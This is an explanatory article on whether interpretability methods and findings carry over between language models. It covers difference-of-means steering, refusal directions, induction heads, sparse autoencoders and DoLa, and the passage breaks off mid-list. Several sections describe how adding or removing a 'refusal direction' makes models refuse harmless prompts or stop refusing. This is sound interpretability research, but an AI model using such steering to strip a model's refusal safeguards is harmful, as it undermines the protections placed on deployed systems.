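# Do interpretability methods or interpretability findings carry over to new language models?

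## What is the difference between a method that transfers and a finding that transfers?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Its work on language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text) produces both methods and findings. A *method* is a procedure that anyone with access to a suitable model's internals can run to learn something about that model. A *finding* is a claim about what is inside a particular model, such as that a certain component copies earlier words or that adding a certain vector makes the model refuse requests. When a new model comes out, every existing finding is about some other model, so whether an earlier result still helps depends on whether it is a method or a finding.

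Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) write in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if separately trained models learn similar internal parts, as the universality hypothesis holds, then lessons from small models will apply to the large ones that people use. If they don't, the field should put its effort into scalable techniques that work directly on the models of interest. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a related distinction between research that describes a single case and research that generalises from a sample. A list of the components that do a job in one model may be a complete result for someone describing that model, but someone who wants to generalise still has to work out what, if anything, another model should have in common with it.

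### The basic objects

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of several "heads" that move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part that works on each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector that runs through the whole stack the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

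An *activation* is the contents of the stream at one token and one layer. A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations that is supposed to represent a concept or behaviour, so that an activation further along it contains more of that concept. Common examples are truthfulness, refusal and sentiment.

The simplest way to get a direction is the *difference of means*. The experimenter records activations at a chosen layer for texts that have a property and texts that lack it, averages each group to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ respectively, and uses $\mu_1-\mu_0$ as the direction. *Steering* then adds this direction, scaled by a strength $\lambda$, to the residual stream while the model runs, so an activation $h$ becomes $h+\lambda(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. The experimenter then checks whether the output changes.

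A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property off the activations without changing them. Probes often pick up features that play no causal role in the model, as *Line of Sight* (2025) points out, so researchers also steer. The best direction for probing is not the best one for steering, however. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two in three models from different families, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. The direction that best detected truthful answers moved the models' preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as far as the plain difference of means did. The claim that a model has a "truthfulness direction" is therefore ambiguous even for a single model.

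A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. The main advantage over the difference of means is that nobody has to name the concepts in advance, but the dictionary is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on.

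Finally, a *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which one attention head records which token preceded each token, and a second head uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

### Two models and one recipe

We can run the difference of means on two imaginary models, with harmful and harmless requests as the two groups of text. Model A has a residual stream of two dimensions. Its average activation is (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so the direction is (2, 0). Model B's residual stream has three dimensions, and its averages are (0, 2, 1) and (0, −1, 1), so its direction is (0, 3, 0). If adding each vector to its own model makes that model refuse harmless requests, the method has worked on both models.

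As lists of numbers, the two vectors have nothing in common that anyone can check. One has two entries and the other has three, so the angle between them is undefined. The numbering of coordinates has no shared meaning across models, so we learn nothing by comparing A's first coordinate with B's second. The lengths, 2 and 3, aren't comparable either, because models can differ greatly in scale. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model, so a push that is enormous in one can be imperceptible in the other.

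Equal width would not fix this. Suppose we copy model A and rotate the copy's residual stream by 90 degrees, so that every activation (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The averages become (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and the direction becomes (0, 2), at right angles to the original (2, 0). If we adjust the weights to account for the rotation, the copy behaves exactly as A did. If $Q$ is the rotation, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream becomes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Since the stream now holds $Qx$, the layer receives $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, the same input as before. A matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream becomes $QW_{\text{out}}$, which rotates its output to match the stream. *ARO* (2026) stresses that everything that reads from or writes to the stream must share the same rotation, from the token embeddings to the output layer. The step that rescales activations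 between layers must also be compatible with the rotation. The common version, RMSNorm, only divides by a vector's overall size, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one must first rewrite such a model in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

This works in real networks too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a language model of their own, and its prediction error barely changed; using a different random seed at the start of training made a much larger difference. But they also found that in a typical layer of a trained 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were wholly arbitrary.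 They tentatively attribute this to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time. Still, knowing that two models each have a few such coordinates is not enough to match the coordinates of one to those of the other.

### A ladder of claims

"The result carries over" can therefore mean several things. From weak to strong:

1. The recipe runs on the second model.
2. The recipe gives a result there that works.
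3. Both models have some direction for the concept.
4. The direction sits at a similar depth in both and has similar side effects.
5. The same mechanism produces the direction and makes use of it in both.
6. The very vector from one model works in the other, number for number.

Claims 1 and 2 are about the method, and the rest are about findings. The claims are ordered by how much they assert, but they don't form a strict chain of implications, because a vector could in principle work in a second model through a quite different mechanism.

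Being able to run the difference-of-means method on a new model shows almost nothing, because the method subtracts one group's average activations from another's, which can be done for any two groups of texts. It would produce a vector even if the prompts were sorted by whether they contain an even number of letters.

Whether the result works has to be tested, and refusal is a good test case. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran the same recipe on 11 open models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, and added that direction back while the model answered harmless prompts that had not been used to compute it. For five of the models, the table gives the highest percentage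 of those prompts refused at any of five steering strengths, with the direction taken from and added at three depths.

| Model | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The recipe works at some depth in four of these five models, but it may not follow that each of the four has a single "refusal direction". *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour, so successful steering does not by itself show that the vector represents the concept. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for the same behaviours from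 seven styles of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, yet the cosine similarity between pairs of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07. If one model can have several nearly perpendicular vectors for one behaviour, the third claim should be only that *some* direction with the right effect exists in each model.

The refusal results begin to differ between models when directions are taken from similar depths. A direction taken three-quarters of the way up works perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B, while the results are reversed for a direction taken a quarter of the way up. Side effects also differ. When Armstrong and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma-2-27B instead of adding it, the model stopped refusing but every response became repetitive. Nine other models passed the coherence check that Gemma-2-27B failed,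 though the check was lenient and allowed up to half the responses to be degenerate.

Refusal rates cannot establish that two models refuse through the same mechanism. Both models might refuse when their activations are pushed along a direction, even if the components that write to and read from that direction differ between them. To check whether the mechanism is the same, researchers have to trace those components in each model and decide what would count as a match.

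The strongest claim is that the same vector works in both models. This is mostly unrealistic for unrelated models, because the vector won't fit if their widths differ, and if their widths match it would work only by luck, since each model's axes are arbitrary. Reuse becomes plausible when one model is a further-trained copy of the other, because it starts from the same coordinates. For unrelated models, researchers instead fit a map between the two spaces and apply it to the direction, so the resulting claim is about both the direction and the map.

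### Four combinations

Since methods and findings are different things, either can carry over without the other.

A method and a finding can both carry over. The same procedure yields a direction in each model, halfway up Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, that makes the model refuse every harmless test prompt at some strength. The procedure transferred, and so did the modest finding that a direction with this effect exists at that depth.

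*The method carries over but the finding does not.* Chughtai and colleagues give an unusually clear example, because the whole algorithm in their networks can be worked out. They trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example to find the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row. Using an approach developed earlier on networks that do clock-style addition, they found a common strategy: the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and read off the answer. Several families of matrices, called irreducible representations, work for this, and a network may use any selection of them. The main network learned two, which accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its outputs. Networks with other random starting points learned different selections, and varied in how many they learned and in what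 order. Knowing which representations one network uses is therefore a poor guide to the next, but the procedure for identifying them worked repeatedly. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for *weak* universality, meaning shared principles with somewhat arbitrary details, and against *strong* universality, where the same features and circuits would appear every time.

*A finding can carry over when the method does not.* In Qwen2.5-72B, a refusal direction taken from three-quarters of the way up the model has full effect, but a recipe that always takes the direction from halfway up fails completely and could wrongly suggest that the model has no refusal direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a different failure. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, five families of factual concepts score above 0.7 on a measure of whether the concept is present, but zero on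 a measure of whether it lines up with what the model's output stage reads. Steering with the difference of means had no effect there, even though the information was in the model, in a form that this method can't act on.

*Neither carries over.* Mistral-7B never refused more than 20% of harmless prompts, whatever the depth or strength of the intervention. The method therefore gave no working result, and there is little sign of a direction that triggers refusal. This may be because the model has little refusal behavior to find, since it refuses only 9% of *harmful* requests without intervention.

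The Qwen case also shows that whether a method transfers depends on what counts as part of the method. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which introduced the refusal direction, scores candidate directions from many layers and token positions and keeps the best one. That direction came from layer 15 of 24 in an early Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and from layer 62 of 80 in one with 72 billion. If the method is defined as searching the layers and then subtracting the direction, it transfers between these two models, but the layer number is a finding that does not transfer, even as a fraction of the depth (0.63 against 0.78).

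### Why methods depend on findings

A method can also fail to carry over, because it works only if the new model has the kind of structure the method is designed to detect.

A second toy example illustrates this for the difference of means. Suppose three matched pairs of texts give activation differences of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and all three differences point within 27 degrees of it. Now suppose the differences are (6, 0), (−1, 4) and (1, −4). The method returns the same average, (2, 0), but this vector describes only the first pair well. The other two differences are nearly perpendicular to it, and one of them points slightly backwards.

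Braun and colleagues found this pattern when they steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. On roughly a third of all test questions, steering moved the model *away* from the intended answer. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. Steering was stronger and backfired less often where the differences within the training examples agreed in direction, and where the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the resulting line. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that steering fails because adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. These results come from one fairly old model and one question format, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere, but the geometric point does not depend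 on them.

Success with the difference of means is therefore evidence about the model as well as the method. If language models generally stored refusal in scattered, inconsistent ways, the method Armstrong and colleagues used should have failed often. It met their criterion for a working direction in ten of eleven models (in one of the ten, after they moved to a different depth). This is some reason to think that language models tend to represent refusal along a fairly coherent direction. That general finding is limited, because it doesn't explain the mechanism and refusal may be an easy case.

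The dependence shows up across concepts too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured how well each concept lines up with the output stage in a Gemma model, then tested whether those scores predicted how strongly steering would work in other models. The rank correlation was 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.88 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly as good as prediction within the same model. Which concepts respond to steering is therefore a finding that carried over between these models. Expecting a method to work on a new model, even if other old findings fail there, relies on at least one old finding, namely that the new model represents the concept in a way the method can pick up.

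## When do two models have the same direction or circuit?

We can only say that a finding carries over if we can describe it in terms that make sense in both models, and the most precise descriptions usually don't. A vector's coordinates mean nothing outside their own model, and neither does an attention head's number within its layer. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who concludes that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, a tiny model with six layers of four heads each, track which adjectives belong to which noun. If the model were retrained from a different random start, we would have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job again. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs, so renumbering them changes nothing. The layer number means a bit more, because layers run in a fixed order.

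Trott treats each trained model as the product of its architecture, starting weights and training data. Nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would look like, and existing models reflect the research and commercial interests of the organisations that built them. Without a representative sample, it helps to ask in what respects a finding could match across models.

### Five axes of correspondence

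Trott proposes five axes along which two components might correspond. Previous-token heads, which draw information from the token just before the current one, can illustrate all five:

- **Functional:** the components do the same job. *All these models contain heads that attend to the previous token.*
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training. *Previous-token heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens.*
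- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same fraction of the depth. *Previous-token heads sit about halfway up.*
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way. *Previous-token heads supply information to induction heads in later layers.*
- **Configurational:** they correspond to the same geometric arrangement. *The weights of previous-token heads occupy one particular region of weight space.*

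Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Two circuits that form at different times can still do the same job, though a match on the other axes makes it more plausible that they are the same kind of thing. He compares this to neuroscience, where researchers group cells by gene expression, connections and firing patterns even though no two brains are identical.

### Induction heads

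Trott's best candidate for a finding that generalises is the induction head. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to the residual stream at each word a record of the word before it. At "sat", the stream now contains the information "preceded by *cat*".
2. In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head searches the earlier text for a position marked "preceded by *cat*", and finds "sat".
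3. The induction head copies "sat" into its output, which makes "sat" a more likely next word.

The rule works for any pair of words, even pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs at least two layers, because one head must write the record to the residual stream before another head can search for it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training and defined induction heads by a test that anyone can run on a new model. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens, repeated. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (*prefix matching*) and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (*copying*). These heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer, just as the models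 became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted the timing of one, the timing of the other shifted too.

Induction heads therefore match across models on the functional and developmental axes, and Trott adds that they tend to sit at similar relative depths. He knows of no work on the configurational axis. Trott says that induction heads share a relational structure by definition, since an induction circuit consists of an induction head and a previous-token head. But the repeated-sequence test that Olsson and colleagues use measures only behaviour. They chose it because tracing the weights is much harder in large models, and argued separately that the heads it identifies have the same mechanism as in small ones. They have causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning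 in small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlational evidence for large models. If a head in a new model passes the test, we know what it does, and we have good but indirect reason to believe that a previous-token head feeds it.

An experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) supports that relation more directly. The researchers took the output of layer 4 from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. Up to that layer, the partly trained model had previous-token heads but no strong prefix-matching heads. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, a small increase, but one that occurred without any training of those heads. The heads whose scores rose were also among the top five prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. If this holds more widely, the random starting weights partly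 determine which heads become prefix-matching heads, which would explain why such heads recur across training runs under different head numbers.

Whether two models have the same circuit also depends on how finely we define its function. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, which may span several tokens. With the token-level heads disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Two models could both have induction heads but rely on each kind to different degrees.

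Induction heads carry over well to new models, plausibly because, as Trott points out, researchers define them in terms of token sequences, which are what models operate on, and finding earlier repetitions clearly helps predict the next token. Researchers who look for deception or sentiment start instead from human categories, which a model may not use.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To see how the axes behave in practice, Trott took about the easiest case available. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. He used four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each that differ in their random seed. That makes 36 models, each of which he examined at 16 checkpoints. At every checkpoint he ran the model on sentences from ten English stories and measured how much each head attended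 to the previous token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, head $h$ gets the score

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $i-1$ when it processes token $i$. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to stand out at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single smooth curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the top score across all models and checkpoints. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The remaining differences were systematic, with larger models developing previous-token attention slightly earlier and faster and reaching a higher peak.

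The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Their relative depth also matched poorly across model sizes, although the middle layers tended to score highest. The positional results changed when Trott instead scored heads by the ratio of attention to the previous token to attention to the current one, while the developmental results stayed essentially the same.

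For this kind of head, when it develops in training generalises better than where it sits in the model. It is unclear how far this result extends, because the largest model has 410 million parameters and all 36 come from one suite with the same training data. The scores also describe where heads attend without showing what the models use them for. Trott acknowledges these limits and presents the study as a minimum test, since researchers who can't establish correspondence between such similar models have little hope of doing so with less similar ones.

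Shared timing is also weaker evidence that two components are the same circuit than one might infer from the 95% figure, because different circuits can form at about the same time. Trott cites several studies in which various specialised circuits begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion training tokens. Most developers also don't publish checkpoints or models trained from other seeds, so outsiders can rarely use the developmental axis on the models they care about most.

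### When can two models' representations not be told apart?

The functional axis has a different weakness, because models can produce the same outputs by different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a stricter test that doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down. It is based on the idea that if two models run the same algorithm, any network that implements one model's algorithm also implements the other's. Nobody can list every such network, so they generate a sample and check whether they can tell the two models' representations apart.

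For each model, the researchers first identify the components that don't matter for the task. Altering those components gives a variant that runs the same algorithm with different internals. They then ask whether model 1 is closer to its own variant or to model 2, and repeat the question from model 2's side. They measure closeness by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's and back, so rotated axes and different widths don't get in the way. (Similarity scores of this kind have problems of their own.) If $s$ is the number of comparisons over $n$ rounds in which a model was at least as close to its own variant, the score is

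$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the model is closer to its own variant in all 20, the two models are easy to tell apart and the score is 0. If it is closer in 10, as expected by chance, the score is 1. If it is closer in 14, the score is 0.6.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so they could not have been told apart by behaviour alone. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network.

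The next test used real models and a task called indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, two of OpenAI's 2019 models, and a different one shared by Pythia models of all sizes. Congruity scores matched this grouping, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M counted as equivalent, so in principle someone could interpret the smaller model and apply the result to the larger one, which is more than 17 times its size.

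That would be very useful, but the evidence is thin. Sun and Toneva compared only two model families, which differ in training data as well as in their circuits, so the scores could partly reflect the training data. Some pairs across the families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why. Middling scores are hard to interpret too. Comparing GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 labelling parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, about the same as comparing two different ways of sorting a list. The test also requires some interpretability work on both models first, to find out which components are irrelevant. Sun and Toneva could take this from earlier studies for indirect objects, but no such studies exist for a new model.

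Their theory explains when similar representations should imply the same algorithm. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the set of circuits that implement one interpretation and the set that implement the other, and let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the error of the best linear maps between the two models' representations. Under several assumptions about how representations depend on circuits,

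$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-\sigma}{L+1}\;\le\; d_{\text{interp}}\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\sigma+2\omega .$$

Here $\sigma$ combines the differences between the models' outputs with how far each layer's representations are from matching those outputs linearly, $L$ limits how sharply the representations can change when the circuit changes, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its representations. The left side implies that the algorithms differ if the representations differ by much more than $\sigma$. Inferring similar algorithms from similar representations depends on $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, which measure how different two circuits can be while still fitting the same interpretation. A vague interpretation such as "it compares the numbers somehow" fits many different circuits, so both $\kappa$ terms are large and even identical representations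 are weak evidence that the algorithms match. We therefore can't say whether two models run "the same algorithm" without specifying the level of detail.

### Stating what a claim asserts

Another proposal concerns the wording of claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many findings fail to generalise because nobody said exactly what they were, and they borrow three notions from causal inference to fix this:

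- The *estimand* is the exact quantity the claim is about. For a steering vector, it might be the average change in the probability of a positive review.
- The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations the claim covers, such as adding multiples of this vector at layer 12 while the model completes movie reviews.
- The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot separate. It might include every other vector that would have changed the reviews just as much.

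They combine these with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which separates three kinds of question: whether two things occur together (*association*), whether changing one changes the other (*intervention*), and what would have happened in one particular case (*counterfactual*). Evidence for one kind doesn't justify claims of a later kind. For instance, a probe's accuracy is evidence only of association.

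In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. This estimate is rough because language models classified the claims, with limited human checking. In a typical case, a paper shows that changing a component changes the output, then calls that component "the" mechanism, although changing other components might have had the same effect.

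An imprecise claim about one model becomes even less precise when it is extended to a second. If the texts used to build a direction always vary sentiment and topic together, analyzing those texts cannot show which of the two the direction represents. Two directions built from these texts in different models may steer reviews equally well, one mostly through sentiment and the other mostly through topic.

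Joshi and colleagues argue that a steering vector's success on a test set is informative about other situations only if the test rules out explanations under which the vector would pass but fail elsewhere. So what the vector represents matters to anyone who wants to rely on it in a new model, even if it doesn't matter for the prompts already tested. They mostly offer vocabulary, though. Causal inference has a theory of *transportability*, which concerns when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another, given the known differences between the two. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a steering vector transports to other models, but they don't work out which differences between models would matter.

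### One claim, several verdicts

One example is the claim that Pythia-1.4B has the same sentiment direction as GPT-2 small. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built sentiment directions separately in several models, using template movie reviews with positive or negative adjectives. To test a direction, they ran a model on a positive and a negative text and swapped the activations along that direction only. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping along the difference-of-means direction reversed the predicted sentiment in 82% of the template reviews but only 17% of phrases from real reviews. A direction optimised to change the output reversed 100% and 54%, and random directions reversed almost none. In GPT-2 small, swapping along the sentiment direction throughout the circuit for the task, at the adjective and the verb, reversed 58%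 of predictions, while swapping the full activations there reversed 97%.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers | Fails | The two residual streams have different widths |
| Functional | Passes | Exchanging activations along each model's own direction often reverses the predicted sentiment |
| Developmental | Untested | The experiments cover only fully trained models |
| Positional | Unclear | Middle layers tended to work best on real reviews, but there is no direct comparison of the two models |
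| Relational | Partial | Both families gather sentiment on neutral tokens for later heads to read: the word "movie" in GPT-2 small, commas in Pythia-2.8B |
| Configurational | Untested | Nobody compared the geometry around the two directions |
| Congruence | Untested | On indirect objects the two families averaged 0.13, but sentiment is a different task |

Passing the functional test depends on a generous threshold. When the direction is computed by difference of means and tested on real reviews, exchanging activations in Pythia-1.4B leaves the prediction unchanged more than 80% of the time, which a stricter researcher could reasonably call a failure. The partial relational match comes from two different tasks and a larger Pythia model, so the resemblance is between patterns rather than traced circuits.

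It is also unclear whether GPT-2 small has a single sentiment direction for Pythia to share. Tigges and colleagues computed the direction in five ways in the first layer and got results with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, which they interpret as noisy versions of one direction. But they also suspect that closer study would split it into more specific kinds of sentiment. And since they found a separate direction for emotionally charged words in general, the evidence fits equally well with the model having one direction for positive sentiment and one for negative, with the "sentiment direction" being the difference between them.

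The evidence supports a narrower claim, stated here as Joshi and colleagues recommend: each model has at least one direction, computed from template movie reviews, along which exchanging activations shifts the predicted sentiment of similar reviews. Whether that is enough depends on the intended use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the classes, that steering needs the right group of directions, and that editing a model's knowledge needs the individual elements. By that standard, the two sentiment directions may count as the same for sorting reviews but not for editing one particular kind of sentiment.

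## How well do interpretability methods work on models they were not developed on?

A method can carry over even when no finding does, but "it works on the new model" can mean three things:

- The method *runs*: it produces a vector or a score.
- It *works as published*: the result has the intended effect with the settings its inventors used.
- It *works after retuning*: the result has the intended effect once someone has searched for settings that suit the new model.

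Retuning requires labelled examples, computing time and some signal that a setting is right. Refusal is visible in a model's output, so an experimenter can increase the steering strength until the model refuses a request. Experimenters have no such signal for a property that the output doesn't reveal.

### What it takes to steer a new model

Difference-of-means steering is one of the easiest methods to rerun on a new model. The experimenter can usually keep the same contrast texts and only has to record the new model's activations on them. To find how many pairs of texts are needed for a stable direction, Braun compared vectors built from 15 to 150 pairs with one built from 500. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 on most of the 36 behaviours. Refusal seems to need far fewer. Armstrong and colleagues got an average of 97% of the usual steering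 effect from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts across the ten models where refusal steering works. But reusing texts assumes that the new model reacts to them as the old one did, which is doubtful for a model like Mistral-7B that rarely refuses harmful requests.

The next choice is the layer. One pass through the model gives activations at every layer, so computing a direction for each takes almost no extra computation. Testing the directions is slower, because the model has to generate answers with each one added.

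The strength has to be found by trial, and it varies a lot. Armstrong and colleagues scaled each direction to the model it came from, so that an activation $h$ became

$$h+\alpha\, m\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction at length 1 and $m$ is the median length of that model's activations on ordinary text. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.2 and took the smallest at which the model refused at least half of the harmless test prompts. That was 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The formula already corrects for the scale of each model's activations, so this eightfold range is what remains after the correction. At Gemma-2-27B's setting, none of the other models would have refused even half of the prompts, and 0.4 would still have been too weak for the three models that needed 0.8. Size doesn't give a rule either. The working strength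 rose with size among the Qwen models, but it was lowest in the largest Gemma.

Finally, researchers have to check interventions for side effects. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used several methods to make four models bring up simple topics, such as coffee or chess, in response to open-ended prompts. Here too they had to tune the strength of the intervention for each method and model. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

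All this still takes little compute by the standards of the field. If each setting is scored on 64 prompts, as in Armstrong and colleagues' main tests, a search over three depths and five strengths requires 960 short answers per model. They ran their whole study, including the transfer of directions between models, on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, though they had to compress the two largest models to fit.

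A sparse autoencoder takes much more work to redo. Bhalla and colleagues give typical dictionary sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a dictionary of 65,000 features with separate encoding and decoding matrices has 2 × 65,000 × 4,096, or about 530 million, weights to train. A difference of means for the same stream has 4,096 numbers and needs no training. Once the autoencoder is trained, people or a strong language model must label the new features from scratch.

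One sparse autoencoder's dictionary covers thousands of concepts, while the difference of means needs new contrast texts for each. It is less clear whether sparse autoencoders are worth the extra work for steering. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, they generally did worse than the *logit lens*, which needs no training data. The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's output matrix to show which word the model would predict next if it stopped at that layer. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the sparse autoencoders' weak results partly to wrong feature labels.

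### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three well-known steering methods on many more models than the original studies used. All the models were transformers, and none of the methods uses the difference of means.

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual, and it builds on the logit lens. Its inventors assumed that factual knowledge enters a model's prediction gradually, mostly in the later layers. A true answer should then gain more probability between an early layer and the last one than a merely plausible answer does. At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, rules out tokens that the final layer considers very unlikely, and scores each remaining token $x$ by

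$$\log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the final layer gives a true answer a probability of 0.3 and a popular misconception 0.4. If an early layer gave them 0.05 and 0.2, DoLa picks the true answer, because its probability has grown sixfold and the misconception's only twofold. If the early layer gave both 0.001, their probabilities have grown 300-fold and 400-fold, so DoLa picks the misconception.

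The original study of DoLa reported results only for Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the best of four ranges of early layers and then the best of six cut-offs for unlikely tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, Llama 1 picked the single true answer 32% of the time with DoLa and 26% without. Pythia's score rose from 23% to 26%. Five models' scores did not change and three models' scores fell, including that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, which dropped from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, a test of picking the correct continuation of a news text, Llama 1's score rose by five points, Pythia's fell by three, and no other model's changed by more than one.

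Even the gain on Llama 1 was smaller than the original study reported. On a second TruthfulQA score, which allows several true answers, the study reported 0.41 without DoLa and 0.64 with it. Its calculation added up raw scores over an answer's tokens without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour an answer for its length. Correcting this lowered the score with DoLa to 0.52.

Da Silva and colleagues think the assumption of gradual growth explains the poor results. When they tracked answers through the layers, true and false ones both stayed improbable until a certain layer, then rose sharply together. In that case, comparing the final layer with an early one provides little useful information, as in the example where both answers start at 0.001.

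The other two methods concern *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model should continue with "slow". Both methods are meant to condense the examples into a vector, so that the model can do the task without any examples in its prompt.

Researchers build a *function vector* in four steps:

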